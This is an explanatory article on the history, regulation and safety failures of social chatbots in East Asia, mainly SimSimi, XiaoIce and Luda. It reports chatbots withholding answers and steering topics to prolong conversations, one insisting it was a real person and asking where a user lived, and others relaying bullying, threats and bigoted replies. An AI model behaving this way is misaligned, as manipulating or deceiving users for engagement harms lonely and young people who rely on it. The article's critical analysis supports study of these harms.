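# Social chatbots in China, Japan and South Korea: their history and safety failures

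## What a social chatbot is and who decides that it has failed

A social chatbot is a conversational program whose main purpose is company, entertainment or emotional exchange rather than completing a task. Firms in South Korea, China and Japan brought such programs to mass audiences years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. In 2002, the Korean studio ISMaker released SimSimi, a yellow cartoon ball that repeats what its users have taught it. Microsoft launched XiaoIce (小冰, "Little Ice") in China in 2014 and its Japanese counterpart, Rinna, in 2015. In 2020, the Korean company Scatter Lab released Luda (이루다), whose persona was a 20-year-old student. Companion apps such as Replika already existed by then. Character chat apps came later. They let users talk or role-play with many AI characters, most of them made by other users.

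Whether a social chatbot had failed depended a good deal on who was judging it. Several of these programs got their makers into trouble, but the complaints had little in common. A messaging company objected to spam accounts, anti-bullying campaigners objected to insults that children could add to a chatbot's replies, and a privacy regulator objected to how a developer had obtained consent.

### Company as the purpose

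A social chatbot differs from an assistant in how long a conversation with it is meant to last. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) sorts conversational systems by conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of exchanges in one conversation. A web search should take one turn, and the search engine has failed if it takes a second. A personal assistant such as Siri should need one to three turns, and a system for customer service or travel planning three to seven. A social chatbot is expected to average ten or more. Shum, He and Li, all at Microsoft, give the example of a user who asks XiaoIce for the time. The program has the answer but withholds it for several turns to prolong the conversation, which would be a bug in an assistant.

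The boundary between social chatbots and other assistants is less clear than the numbers make it look. XiaoIce could also report the weather and dim the bedroom lights, and many people now turn to general assistants such as ChatGPT for company. If social chatbots are defined by their purpose, a general assistant doesn't become one because somebody confides in it, but its developer can make it one by building a companion into it.

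Chinese law now makes a similar distinction. The interim rules on human-like AI interaction services (the 2026 Measures) took effect on July 15, as Chen (2026) reported in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services that simulate a person's character, thinking and style of communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, unless these involve such interaction. A general assistant can still come under the rules, because a company must carry out a safety assessment before adding a companion feature to an existing product. The legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the definition still needs work and propose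 adding a list of covered services to it. Their concern is reasonable, because whether an interaction is "ongoing" and "emotional" depends partly on how the user uses the program, which the company may not have planned.

Most social chatbots also have a persona, a fixed character with an age, sex, manner and backstory that the developer wants the program to present. On WeChat, XiaoIce was an affectionate 18-year-old girl with a sense of humour. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) explains that Microsoft made different personas for different regions and platforms. Personas make it harder to say when a chatbot has malfunctioned, because sarcasm that would be a fault in a bank's help desk may be what the designers intended for a fictional teenager.

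### Who wrote the reply

When a chatbot sends an ugly reply, it helps to know where it came from. Suppose a user types "I failed my maths exam."

A user-taught chatbot looks for that sentence in a store and returns an answer that another user has typed in for it. According to SimSimi's App Store description, tens of millions of people have taught the program by entering pairs of questions and answers. The Next Web's *This obscure Korean bot has quietly turned into a swearing machine* (2016) reports that the program picks at random among its stored answers and learns only from what people enter by hand, not from ordinary conversation. Our user might therefore read "Me too, let's get fried chicken" or "Still not as thick as Jisoo in class 3", depending on what other users have entered and which answer the program picks.

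The mechanism is open to deliberate abuse because everyone who uses the program later can see what one person taught it. As International Business Times explained in *What is SimSimi?*, the trigger can be a person's name, so anyone who enters a classmate's name gets back whatever the class bully has attached to it. When users report threats or leaked personal details, the company replies that someone must have taught the program those words, which is true but omits the company's own decision to let strangers teach it.

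A retrieval-based chatbot also returns stored sentences, but they come from human conversations and were not written for it. The developer collects pairs of messages and replies and indexes each reply by the message that prompted it. When a new message arrives, the program searches for similar old messages, ranks the replies they received and sends the best one. The message about the failed exam might now bring the reply "Same. Mum will kill me. Still meeting at exit 4 at six?", which includes a plan from someone else's conversation. XiaoIce retrieved up to 400 candidate replies at a time, and by 2018 some 70 percent of its replies came from its own past conversations, according to Zhou and colleagues.

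That reads naturally because a person wrote it, to somebody else, about another exam. But the reply may not fit the new conversation, and even a harmless "Yes" can offend after the wrong question. It also carries the tone of its source. *Microsoft cries 'murder' after suspension of Xiaobing robot* (Gao, 2014) reported that XiaoIce's developers had gathered about 15 million snippets from Chinese blogs and forums, and that they admitted the result could be talkative and cynical. If the source was a private conversation, the chatbot repeats private text. Luda's store of answers held sentences from real conversations on KakaoTalk, the Korean messaging service. South Korea's data protection regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), found that Scatter Lab had not pseudonymised them, according to a note by the law firm Shin & Kim, *개인정보보호위원회의 ‘이루다’ 제재처분에 비추어 본 비정형 데이터 활용에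 관한 법적 쟁점* (2021).

A generative chatbot composes its reply. Engineers train a neural network on a large collection of message-and-reply pairs. The network turns the incoming message into a set of numbers and then produces the answer one word at a time, each word depending on the message and on the words already chosen. If $Q$ is the user's message and $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the words of the reply $R$, the probability of the whole reply is

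$$p(R \mid Q) = \prod_{t} p(r_t \mid Q, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}).$$

XiaoIce's generator also took in two sets of numbers, one describing the user and one the persona. Zhou and colleagues show that without information like this, a generator may give its age as 16 and a moment later as 18.

Such a program can answer on any subject, including subjects that never came up in its training data, but nobody has read the answer before the user does. It might be "Sorry, that's rough. Which part went wrong?" or "Exams are pointless, just leave school." *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) describes three faults. In the "instigator" effect, the program produces harmful content itself. The paper also calls this the Tay effect, after the chatbot that Microsoft withdrew from Twitter in 2016. In the "yea-sayer" effect, the program agrees with something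 harmful that the user has written. In the "impostor" effect, it gives unsafe advice where safety is at stake, for instance on mixing alcohol with painkillers. Cleaner training data helps with the instigator effect but does much less for the other two, because whether a reply such as "I agree with you!" is harmful depends on what came before it.

Real products mix these methods. XiaoIce used only retrieval until it gained neural generation in 2017, so it is often unclear which method produced a particular reply.

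### Guests on someone else's platform

Most of these programs ran inside messaging services. The idea was older and partly American. ActiveBuddy built SmarterChild for instant messaging in 2001, as Hsu (2025) recounts in *SmarterChild*. By 2018 XiaoIce and its sister bots ran on more than 40 platforms, including WeChat and QQ in China, LINE in Japan and Indonesia, and Facebook Messenger in the United States and India. Luda also ran on Facebook Messenger and drew more than 750,000 users there in under a month, as the Future of Privacy Forum reports in *South Korea*. The conversations that Scatter Lab used for Luda came from KakaoTalk, where people had written them.

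Messaging apps appealed to developers because they already had users, who could chat with the bot from their contact list without installing anything. Group chats also introduced the chatbot to more people. Users added XiaoIce to 1.5 million WeChat groups, a tenth of all the groups on the service according to China Daily's *Microsoft tries again with chat robot Xiaobing* (2014). Zhou and colleagues report that this happened in the first 72 hours.

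The host platform could also shut a chatbot down within hours. Microsoft had put about 100,000 XiaoIce accounts on WeChat, each of which looked like an ordinary user profile. Three days later, on June 1, 2014, WeChat's owner Tencent deleted nearly all of them. In the South China Morning Post's *WeChat, Microsoft trade fire over 'killing' of chatbot*, Microsoft complained that many had vanished within two hours and "without prior notice". Tencent, citing its own user policies, accused the program of nudging users to bring it into group chats and of creating spam accounts in bulk. Microsoft denied this and said that its customers' data was safe. Microsoft had announced an exclusive partnership with Tencent, but Tencent said it had nothing to do with XiaoIce.

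Later removals came with less explanation. When Tencent took XiaoIce and another chatbot, BabyQ, off QQ in August 2017, it said only that outside companies supplied the services and that it was "adjusting" them, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's Tencent Takes Down Chatbot After it Criticizes the Ruling Party*. In 2019 it banned XiaoIce for a third time, citing a regulation on public accounts. The South China Morning Post noted that Tencent did not say what the chatbot had done to break the regulation. Such removals are good evidence that the platform, or someone it had to listen to, was unhappy, but they show little about what the chatbot did.

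The 2026 Measures make part of this private power a legal duty for app stores in China. The stores must now check that a human-like interaction service has completed its safety assessment and filing before they list it, and must act against services that break the rules, removing them if necessary.

### Failure by whose standard

AI safety researchers would call many of these episodes misalignment. Here the word means a gap between what a chatbot does and what some party (its developer, a user, the public or the state) thinks it should do. The term means very little unless that party is named. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), a diary study of people using AI, argues that the term is often an "empty signifier" and proposes looking for misalignment in the judgments users make in context.

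That suits a private conversation but fits these cases less well, because some of the people harmed never used the chatbot. They include the classmate whose name someone typed into SimSimi and the KakaoTalk user whose words turned up in Luda's store of answers.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats such disputes as conflicts over authority and representation, in which the main task is to decide which humans and values count, and by what process. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) offers a more practical scheme, which sorts failures among four parties (the AI system, the user, the developer and society) by who gains at whose expense. The AI system or the developer may gain at the expense of the user or society, and the user and society may each gain at the other's expense. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026)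 focuses on developers who profit at the user's expense, the usual charge against a companion chatbot tuned to keep a lonely person talking.

The scheme is harder to apply when the dispute is political, because it treats society as one party, while the public and the state may want different things. If a platform removes a chatbot for an unwelcome remark about the ruling party, one observer will see a program that harmed society and another a state that silenced a conversation its users enjoyed. Shum and colleagues ask that a social chatbot's replies comply with "universal and local ethical standards", but a reply cannot comply with both when they conflict.

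Four situations are easy to run together here, and they call for different remedies.

A chatbot may behave in ways its developer did not intend. Some of these faults are harmless, as when the generator gives its age as 16 and then 18. Luda's racist and homophobic replies were harmful, though presumably also unintended by Scatter Lab. In such cases the developer and the critics both want the fault corrected, and the solution is technical.

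A chatbot can also have bad effects when it works as its developer intended. Zhou and colleagues themselves warn that XiaoIce's "perfect" personality might leave some users addicted. Such addiction would result from the chatbot's intended design rather than a software fault.

Users may also abuse a chatbot. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), which examines harmful behaviour by the companion app Replika, classifies the program's role by who started the harm and how directly the program took part. A program that starts the harm and carries it out is a "perpetrator"; one that joins in after the user has started is a "facilitator". This works well for a conversation between one person and one program, but not for user-taught chatbots, where the bully who enters an insult and the child who reads it are different users. The program looks like the attacker to the child even though the bully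 is using it as a tool.

Finally, a developer may break the law regardless of what its chatbot says. The PIPC found eight violations in the Luda case and imposed 103.3 million won in fines and penalties, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. Among other things, it objected that Scatter Lab had asked people to consent to "new service development", which was too vague to count as consent to building Luda. Public anger over the chatbot's language prompted the investigation, but Scatter Lab would have broken the same rules even if Luda had always been polite.

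Hardly anyone involved called these failures misalignment. Tencent referred to user policies, and the PIPC referred to unlawful processing of personal information. Dinan and colleagues write about "safety", and concede that the notion is ill-defined and that safe language varies between cultures. When the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, issued the 2026 Measures with four other government bodies, its official listed harm to minors, threats to information security, risks to health and safety, and ethical problems. Jiang (2026), in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, quotes the phrase "well-aligned use", but the phrase refers to uses of the technology, such as care for the elderly, rather than to a model's behaviour.

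### Timeline, 2002 to 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | ISMaker releases SimSimi in South Korea | The Next Web |
| May–June 2014 | Microsoft launches XiaoIce on WeChat; Tencent removes it within days | Gao |
| 2015 | Microsoft launches Rinna in Japan | Shum and colleagues |
| March 2016 | Microsoft launches and withdraws Tay, an English-language chatbot on Twitter | Dinan and colleagues |
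| March 2017 | Restriction of SimSimi in Ireland amid complaints of cyberbullying | International Business Times |
| August 2017 | Tencent takes BabyQ and XiaoIce off QQ | Radio Free Asia |
| 2019 | Tencent bans XiaoIce for a third time | South China Morning Post |
| December 2020–January 2021 | Scatter Lab launches Luda; the PIPC opens an investigation on January 12 | Future of Privacy Forum |
| April 28, 2021 | The PIPC penalises Scatter Lab | Asia Business Daily |
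| April 10, 2026 | The CAC and four other bodies issue the 2026 Measures | Jiang |
| July 15, 2026 | The 2026 Measures take effect | Chen |

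## SimSimi and speech taught by users

SimSimi, the oldest of these programs, began as a marketing robot for a bedding business. In 2002 Choi Jeong-hoe, just out of university, was buying fabric in Seoul's Dongdaemun market, making it into bedding and selling it online. Sales were poor, so he wrote a robot that people could add as a friend and use to look things up by number (1 for the weather, 2 for stocks). When people started chatting to it, Choi entered about 500 words so that it could give simple answers, and as traffic grew he let users supply the answers themselves. SimSimi had had more than 400 million users by the time Choi told this story to Han (2023), in *Choi Jeonghoe, CEO of Simsimi, "ChatGPT Emergence Will Deepen Winner-Takes-All"*.

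SimSimi's name comes from the Korean word for "bored". Microsoft used SimSimi as the benchmark for its first version of XiaoIce in 2014, and Zhou and colleagues write that SimSimi inspired how they designed and deployed their own chatbot.

### How a reply gets in and how it gets out

Users teach SimSimi by entering a phrase and a reply to it, and the app prompts them for a reply when it has none stored, according to *Chatbots' Empathetic Conversations and Responses* (2025). This makes it easy to teach the app a reply to a classmate's name, because the database probably doesn't have one yet.

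SimSimi adds the new pair to its main database, which serves all users and held more than 115 million pairs by 2025. The next person to type the phrase sees the reply beside a yellow cartoon ball, with no indication of who wrote it.

Accounts differ on how SimSimi chooses among its stored answers. In 2016 The Next Web described a random choice. *User-Chatbot Conversations During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2023) describes a search in which the program compares the user's message with stored conversations, using both the similarity of the text and a numerical representation of the context, and returns the best match. The paper's researchers had access to SimSimi's chat data, so their account is probably the better guide to the recent app.

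Removing a sentence from SimSimi takes longer than teaching it one. A user can flag a reply, and the company then decides what to do with it. The person who taught the sentence can find it in a list headed "Words taught by me". In *SimSimi* (2017), Twiss Green, a British school, recommended that parents check this list.

Suppose the database holds four replies to the name Jisoo. One is "Jisoo is a good laugh" and the other three are insults. If the program draws at random, with equal chances, anyone who types the name gets an insult three times in four. Jisoo reports one of the insults and the company deletes it. Two of the three remaining replies are insults, so the chance is still two in three. Deleting another brings it down to one in two, and only the third deletion brings it to zero. In general, with $k$ insults among $n$ replies, one deletion changes the chance of an insult from

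$$\frac{k}{n} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{k-1}{n-1}.$$

A child in this position would probably check more than once. If Jisoo types her name five times, the chance of at least one insult is $1 - (1/4)^5$, or 99.9 percent, before the first deletion and $1 - (1/3)^5$, or 99.6 percent, after it. The bully can retype a deleted insult in seconds. Her friends could teach more kind replies instead, but with all three insults still in place, they would need to add 26 to reduce the chance of an insult to one in ten each time she types her name.

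Ranking the replies changes the odds that an insult will appear but does not remove the problem. If a user types only "Jisoo", all four stored phrases match equally well, and the program can use only the context of the conversation to choose between them. The same insult might come up every time or never, and if the top reply is deleted, the next one takes its place. The database also cannot distinguish the Jisoo the bully meant from any other. Twiss Green warned parents that a reply aimed at one child could appear for anyone with the same or a similar name.

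### Why this is not machine learning in the usual sense

SimSimi does not learn from conversation, so swearing at it does not change what it shows other users. It differs in this respect from Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, which picked up what people tweeted at it. Press reports nonetheless tended to describe SimSimi as an artificial intelligence that picks up language from its users.

SimSimi is easier to clean than a trained model because each bad reply is a separate entry. The company can find and delete these entries one at a time, and act against the accounts that created them. When engineers train a neural network on an abusive sentence, the training slightly changes many of the network's parameters, and nobody can afterwards point to where the sentence is stored. SimSimi's company still cannot foresee what users will type next.

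### Thailand, 2012

SimSimi went international in 2012, and by early February it was a craze in Thailand. Thai users had taught it to swear. The Nation reported in *Libel warning over sharp-tongued chat robot* that it also returned offensive remarks when people typed certain names, particularly those of politicians.

Several officials objected, for different reasons. The head of the Culture Ministry's surveillance bureau complained about the swearing on February 2. Culture Minister Sukumol Kunplome worried more that people were talking to a program instead of to friends and family, and said the next day that "normal people don't do that". Siam Voices' *Foul-mouthed chat app has Thai Cultural Heralds up in arms* (2012) quotes her remark from the Bangkok Post. Information and Communications Technology Minister Anudith Nakornthap threatened to prosecute users for libel if they posted defamatory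 replies online, even if the program had written them, and gave out a telephone hotline for reports.

Anudith's warning oddly blamed the person who posted a remark about a politician. The app let users share their conversations on Facebook, so that person might only have typed the politician's name and found the answer funny. The user who had taught the app the remark was anonymous, and the developer was in South Korea.

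Sources differ on whether Thailand banned SimSimi. A TelecomAsia headline of February 7, 2012 announced a ban, and some later accounts repeat it, but other reports from that week describe only a request to the developer. According to The Nation, the Culture Ministry wanted the developer to help remove rude comments, and Sukumol said that officials could not screen SimSimi the way they monitored the internet. PRI (2012) reported that the developer had agreed to take a list of Thai curse words and erase them, and Siam Voices also described an agreement to remove offensive phrases. In 2017, International Business Times wrote only that Thailand had "reportedly" banned the app. The Next Web listed Thailand among the countries where SimSimi had millions of users in 2016, which makes a lasting ban unlikely. A short block is possible, but there is better evidence that the ministry and the developer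 agreed to remove the offensive language.

### Ireland, March 2017

In March 2017 SimSimi became the most downloaded app in Ireland, and pupils who typed in their own names got back anonymous insults. Schools sent letters and text messages to parents, according to The Irish Times' *SimSimi app linked to bullying suspends access to Irish users*. TheJournal.ie's *Controversial 'bullying' app SimSimi goes offline in Ireland* reports that Cliona Curley of the charity CyberSafe Ireland said on the radio that she could already see children using the app for bullying. It also quotes a mother who had found "vile comments" about her daughter. The company told the mother that it would need 15 days to deal with her request, and offered three other ways to get the comments deleted.

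Twiss Green pointed out that a child who doesn't use SimSimi doesn't know what insults it contains about her, so bullies tend to tell her or get a friend to do it. The school advised adults to ask an upset child how she had found out about the app. The answer may help identify who wrote the insults.

The company cut off Irish users on March 29, according to *The digital playground bully* (Dodd, 2017). People could still download the app, but it answered every message with "I do not talk in Ireland for a while." The block did not cover Northern Ireland, where schools were also warning parents and police asked them to check their children's phones. An International Business Times reporter, trying the app from Britain, typed in the name Emily and got back a sexual insult and the advice that she needed to improve her grades, which somebody had presumably written about a particular schoolgirl.

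### Brazil, April 2018

A year later the company suspended SimSimi in Brazil, where the app was popular with children, after accusations that it was bullying them and sending them sexual messages and death threats. This time the developer publicly acknowledged the harm, calling the suspension inevitable because the app had had a significant negative effect on Brazilian society in the preceding days.

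The Irish complaints centred on names. The Brazilian ones also covered messages that could frighten a child unknown to the person who wrote them. A threat in SimSimi is a stored sentence, not a message from someone who knows where the reader lives, but a nine-year-old can't be expected to know that. In its help text, the company tells users who think the program is watching them through the camera that it has no camera access, and that someone taught it a line such as "I'm watching you" to embarrass people.

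### "Totally taught by users"

Before the Irish complaints began, the company had already stated in its Windows app store description, which Dodd quotes, that SimSimi's replies were "totally taught by users and not intended by the developer". It blamed "some abusers" for the nasty ones.

This is correct as a statement about authorship, and it carries some weight. A pupil, not an engineer in Seoul, wrote that Emily should improve her grades. That pupil is a bully whatever software she used, and could have written the same thing on a wall. The app also had age ratings (17+ in Apple's store, 16 in Google's), although primary school pupils were using it.

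But the company takes credit for the fact that users write the replies when those replies are kind. Choi told Han that every sentence in SimSimi comes from a human being, and presented this as its advantage over other chatbots. He gave the example of a user who writes "I'm having a hard time these days" and receives comfort that a stranger once typed for someone they would never meet. The insult to Emily reached her in the same way. If the design deserves praise for the comfort, it is difficult to see why it would bear no responsibility for the insult.

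The comparison with a graffiti wall is also a bit too generous, because SimSimi takes one person's sentence, removes any sign of who wrote it, and presents it to someone else as the reply of a friendly cartoon character. Liam Hackett of the anti-bullying group Ditch the Label thought this could itself cause paranoia, since the target sees a robot and can hardly find out who is behind it. He argued that the developer had a "duty of care" to suspend the service for young people. Even police officers in Northern Ireland who tried the app described it as a chat room with "a very abusive computer".

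Reading everything users teach may be feasible, so even the better defence, that there is too much to read, is open to doubt. The 115 million pairs in the database by 2025 had built up over some 23 years, or about 14,000 a day. Song (2021), in *Analyzing Discourse Data on Chatbot "SimSimi"*, an art project that coloured taught sentences by how toxic, sexual or insulting they were, shows a similar figure of 14,400 for each day of one year. At five seconds a sentence, reading 14,000 would take under 20 hours of work a day. This rough estimate leaves out deleted entries, a craze in one country's schools would bring far more than the average, and the company would need readers for dozens of languages. Still, a sentence needs checking only once, before it goes live, while the program may show it for years. *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* (2023)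 puts the traffic at up to 200 million messages a day, so checking sentences when they are taught would take far less work than checking messages as they are sent.

The company could also have refused phrases containing personal names, or held them for review. Thai ministers were complaining about insults attached to names in February 2012, five years before Irish schools were and well before 2016, when Choi says SimSimi's ethical problems abroad began. After that, the company had good reason to know what some users would write, but it still chose to publish their phrases unread.

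### Filters, panels and the app today

At the time of the Irish suspension, SimSimi had safeguards, but most relied on the person at risk to use them. *Explained*, by the Irish internet safety service Webwise, lists a setting to reduce bad words, a button for reporting replies and a "Name Protect Tool". A user who entered her name in this tool stopped anyone else from teaching replies to it. This addressed the main problem in Ireland, but a child had to know about the app, install it and find the setting before her classmates taught it replies to her name.

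Choi says that the company then spent about three years developing technology to deal with abusive language. It now sells a bad-language detector to other firms. *Hate Speech Detection in Chatbot Data Using KoELECTRA* (Shin, Chin and colleagues, 2021), a study by academic researchers and SimSimi staff including Choi, describes how the company has replies rated. At least ten panellists judge each reply against seven criteria, which include sexual content, bullying, hatred of a group and the sexual depiction of children. A reply's score is the share of panellists who call it bad, so one that four out of ten object to gets 0.4.

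The researchers took 351,432 rated replies, about 5 percent of the collection, and used 90 percent of them to train a Korean language model to classify replies as low, medium or high. The model classified 86 percent of the remaining replies correctly. Its F1 score, which combines how many of the bad replies a detector catches with how many of the replies it flags are bad, was lower, at 0.66. The researchers tested a publicly available model, so these figures may not apply to the detector that the company sells.

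The model was more likely to miss abuse when words were misspelled or broken up with symbols. It also flagged harmless remarks by minorities too often. For example, one person had taught SimSimi to answer "You gay?" with "I'm gay". The model rated this reply medium, although nine in ten panellists would have passed it. The panels also missed some abuse, giving a score of zero to a slang phrase that tells Korean men to kill themselves.

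For the kind of abuse seen in Ireland, the model's largest weakness is that its input included only the reply, not the phrase that triggered it. "Everyone wishes she'd change schools" contains no bad word, but it becomes bullying when the triggering phrase is a girl's name. Shin and colleagues recommend training on the phrase and reply together.

Outside pressure since then has been mild. In September 2023 the Korea Internet Self-governance Organization (KISO), an industry body, published ethical guidelines for chatbots, which members apply voluntarily. KISO (2023) listed SimSimi and Luda's developer, Scatter Lab, among the companies on its new-technology committee.

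SimSimi is still running, and Brazilians can download it again. Some reviewers on its Brazilian App Store page complained that it had become dull without the swearing, and one argued that an app not meant for children did not need so much caution. Complaints elsewhere are mostly about advertisements and payment plans. The company now has a content policy for all languages and restricts the app by age because, it says, "perfect safety cannot be guaranteed".

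SimSimi now has two kinds of chatbot. Anyone can still teach the original, now called "Everyone's SimSimi", but a user can also own a "Personal SimSimi", which may reply automatically or pass on what its owner is typing live. One reviewer, who had wanted to practise Spanish, wrote that SimSimi gave her an Instagram account to follow, insisted that it was a real person and asked where she lived. These replies may have been old sentences written by several strangers, or one stranger may have been typing to her live.

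## XiaoIce and emotional engagement as a design goal

Microsoft designed XiaoIce to favour replies that kept people talking, whereas SimSimi's company let its users decide what a good reply was.

Microsoft staff in China who worked on the Bing search engine started XiaoIce at the end of 2013. Their leader, Li Di, recalled in an interview with Zhao (2026), *独家对话“小冰之父”*, that everyone else was building voice assistants, which his team thought was a mistake. The team code-named its project "Social Agent". According to Sixth Tone's *The AI Girlfriend Seducing China’s Lonely Men*, Li has also called XiaoIce deliberately "useless", meaning that conversation took priority over work.

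Zhou, Li and colleagues explain that, to choose XiaoIce's persona, the team collected the conversations of millions of people and labelled each person as "desired" or not, depending on whether they swore, bullied others or made inappropriate requests. Most of the "desired" people were young women, so the team made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl on WeChat. (Shum and colleagues had given her age as 19.) Li told Sixth Tone that by 2020, three quarters of XiaoIce's Chinese users were male, and most lived in small towns and villages.

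Microsoft launched XiaoIce on May 29, 2014, and had a second version out by July, after Tencent had removed the first from WeChat. Zhou and colleagues give these figures for the first six generations:

| Generation | Launch | Average CPS | Active users | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2014 | 5 | 2.9 million | Text chat with retrieved replies |
| 2 | July 2014 | 7 | 5 million | Answers from Bing; more than one platform |
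| 3 | August 2015 | 19 | 20 million | Images and voice; launch in Japan |
| 4 | August 2016 | 23 | 150 million | Real-time vision; chat about music and films; launch in the United States |
| 5 | August 2017 | 23 | 500 million | Neural generation; phone-style voice calls; launch in India and Indonesia |
| 6 | July 2018 | 23 | 660 million | Empathetic computing; control of smart devices |

The 660 million "active" users were subscribers, so the count may include many people who added XiaoIce once and forgot about it. Other figures from the same years are far lower. Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft spoke of over 40 million Chinese users in November 2016, and in early 2018 Shum and colleagues gave a worldwide total of more than 100 million. The 660 million figure also appears unchanged three years later in Laurie Chen's (2021) report for AFP.

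### A conversation as a series of decisions

Zhou and colleagues wanted XiaoIce to have what they call IQ, EQ and personality. IQ covers knowledge, memory, the understanding of language and images, and the skills for particular tasks. EQ covers empathy and social skill, such as sensing when to change the subject and when to listen. Personality means behaving consistently enough for users to know what to expect.

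They also propose a test for empathy, which imagines people dividing their time between human and machine company. If a person enjoys the machine's company, the machine counts as "empathetic". A machine can therefore pass even if talking to it does the user no good.

The paper models a conversation as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of making one choice after another when the results are uncertain. An MDP consists of

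- a set of states,
- the actions available in each state,
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action,
- a reward for each step.

"Markov" means that the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the next one. In XiaoIce's case the state summarises the conversation so far and the action is a reply. The user's response then supplies both the reward and the next state. A rule for choosing actions is called a policy, written $\pi$, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over a conversation of $T$ turns:

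$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right].$$

Zhou and colleagues equate the reward with expected CPS. The simplest way to make the two equal is to give one point per turn, $r_t = 1$. The rewards then add up to the number of turns, $T$, and the best policy is the one that produces the longest conversations on average.

In XiaoIce, a top-level policy picks a skill, such as recommending a song, and that skill then picks each reply until it finishes. The mathematical term for such a bundle of actions is an "option".

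The XiaoIce team wrote some of the rules by hand, trained many separate classifiers, and ran A/B tests, in which some users get a new version and others keep the old one. The tests usually measured expected CPS and the number of active users. Zhou and colleagues leave joint training of the whole system to future work. The pressure towards longer conversations therefore came mostly from people deciding what to build and keep, not from an algorithm that trained XiaoIce end to end to prolong them.

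### What XiaoIce records about the user

The dialogue manager controls the conversation and keeps a working memory, which holds what both sides have written, the people and things they have mentioned, and labels for the user's emotions. This memory starts empty in each session, but the system also keeps a lasting profile of every active user.

At each turn, the dialogue manager chooses which component should respond. Ordinary text goes to Core Chat and pictures go to Image Commenting. Some messages trigger a special skill, such as giving nutrition facts for a photograph of food or comforting a user who sends a very unhappy message. If several skills could respond, the manager compares their confidence scores and preset priorities, and avoids switching between skills too often.

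Within Core Chat, a topic manager changes the subject when XiaoIce has run out of things to say or the user seems bored, which it infers from answers such as "OK", "I see" and "go on". It chooses the new topic based partly on the user's interests and partly on how often other users have taken the topic up. In the paper's example, a man complains that he is bored and says he is going to bed. XiaoIce mentions its favourite singer, then one of the singer's songs, and they end up discussing concert tickets.

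The empathetic computing module supplies the information for these choices. It first rewrites the user's message so that it makes sense on its own, for instance by replacing "him" with the singer's name. Classifiers then record the topic, the user's intention (one of 11 types, such as a greeting or a request), the user's mood and how it is changing, and the user's opinion of the topic. If the program can identify the user, it adds their age, sex, interests, occupation and personality. It describes the man who was going to bed as a quiet, serious salesman of 25 who likes singing and whose mood has gone from sad and nervous to neutral.

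A second record describes the reply XiaoIce should give. The reply should usually stay on the user's topic, sound positive and fit the persona, which is listed as an 18-year-old female with the occupation "AI chatbot". The team trained the classifiers on 10,000 hand-labelled conversations.

A good friend also remembers much of what XiaoIce stores in a user's profile, but XiaoIce uses the same profile both to comfort a nervous salesman and to find the subject most likely to keep him talking.

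### How it finds and ranks a reply

Core Chat gathers possible replies from three sources, including a store of message-and-reply pairs and a neural generator that writes up to 20 candidates. By May 2018, the store held more than 30 billion pairs from XiaoIce's own conversations. The team filtered it to remove personal details and replies that did not suit the persona.

The third is a collection of sentences from public lectures and news reports. Nobody wrote these as replies, so the program connects them to a user's message with a knowledge graph, a map of which things people tend to mention together. If a user asks about Beijing, the program uses the graph to add "Badaling Great Wall" and "Beijing snacks" to the search, so it can also find sentences about those related topics.

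A ranking model scores every candidate reply on how well it fits the latest message and the conversation as a whole, and on how closely it matches the emotional record for the reply. For a candidate from a stored pair, the model also compares the stored message with the new one. The program then picks at random among the candidates that score above a threshold, so the same message can get different replies.

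The ranker learned from 50,000 dialogues in which people rated each reply 0, 1 or 2. A 0 means the reply is irrelevant or lacks empathy and will probably end the conversation. A reply rated 1 will probably keep the conversation going. A reply rated 2 fits the persona, delights the user and will probably "drive the conversation".

In one of the paper's examples, a user has a stomach ache. Telling the user that exercise is healthy scores 0, asking whether they have been drinking hot water scores 1, and "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" scores 2. The last reply is kind and may be a good one for a mild ache, but the scale has no separate score for whether the advice would help. A suggestion to see a doctor would fit the description of a 0 fairly well if it ended the chat.

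The XiaoIce team trained Image Commenting on 28 million images, each with six comments. It rated the comments by how often users had responded to them, without using human judges.

Combining retrieval with neural generation improved XiaoIce's replies. Three judges rated answers in about 4,000 conversations on a scale of 0 to 2. Replies retrieved from stored pairs of messages and responses averaged 0.87, those from the neural generator averaged 0.40, and those from the two together averaged 1.09. Two thirds of the generator's replies scored 0 when it worked alone, which explains why Microsoft kept using retrieval long after neural generation became popular.

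If no candidate reply is good enough, XiaoIce uses a line written by staff. The team avoided "I don't know" because it is dull and preferred lines such as "Hmmm, difficult to say. What do you think?"

By 2018 XiaoIce also had 230 skills, having gained nearly one a week since its launch. Some carry out tasks, such as playing a song or reporting the weather, and the weather report may include a suggestion for an outing. Others help users make things, and more than four million people had used XiaoIce to write poems. A third group, called "deep engagement", is meant to meet users' emotional and intellectual needs. It includes counting sheep with people who can't sleep and a programme called "Comforting Me for 33 Days", which XiaoIce had started in over 50 million sessions after detecting signs of extreme unhappiness.

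### Where the figure of 23 comes from

To estimate expected CPS, the team averaged the length of conversations with millions of users, typically over one to six months. The result for July 2018 was 23 turns. Zhou and colleagues compare this with 14.6 for the latest chatbots in Amazon's Alexa competition and 9 for conversations between people.

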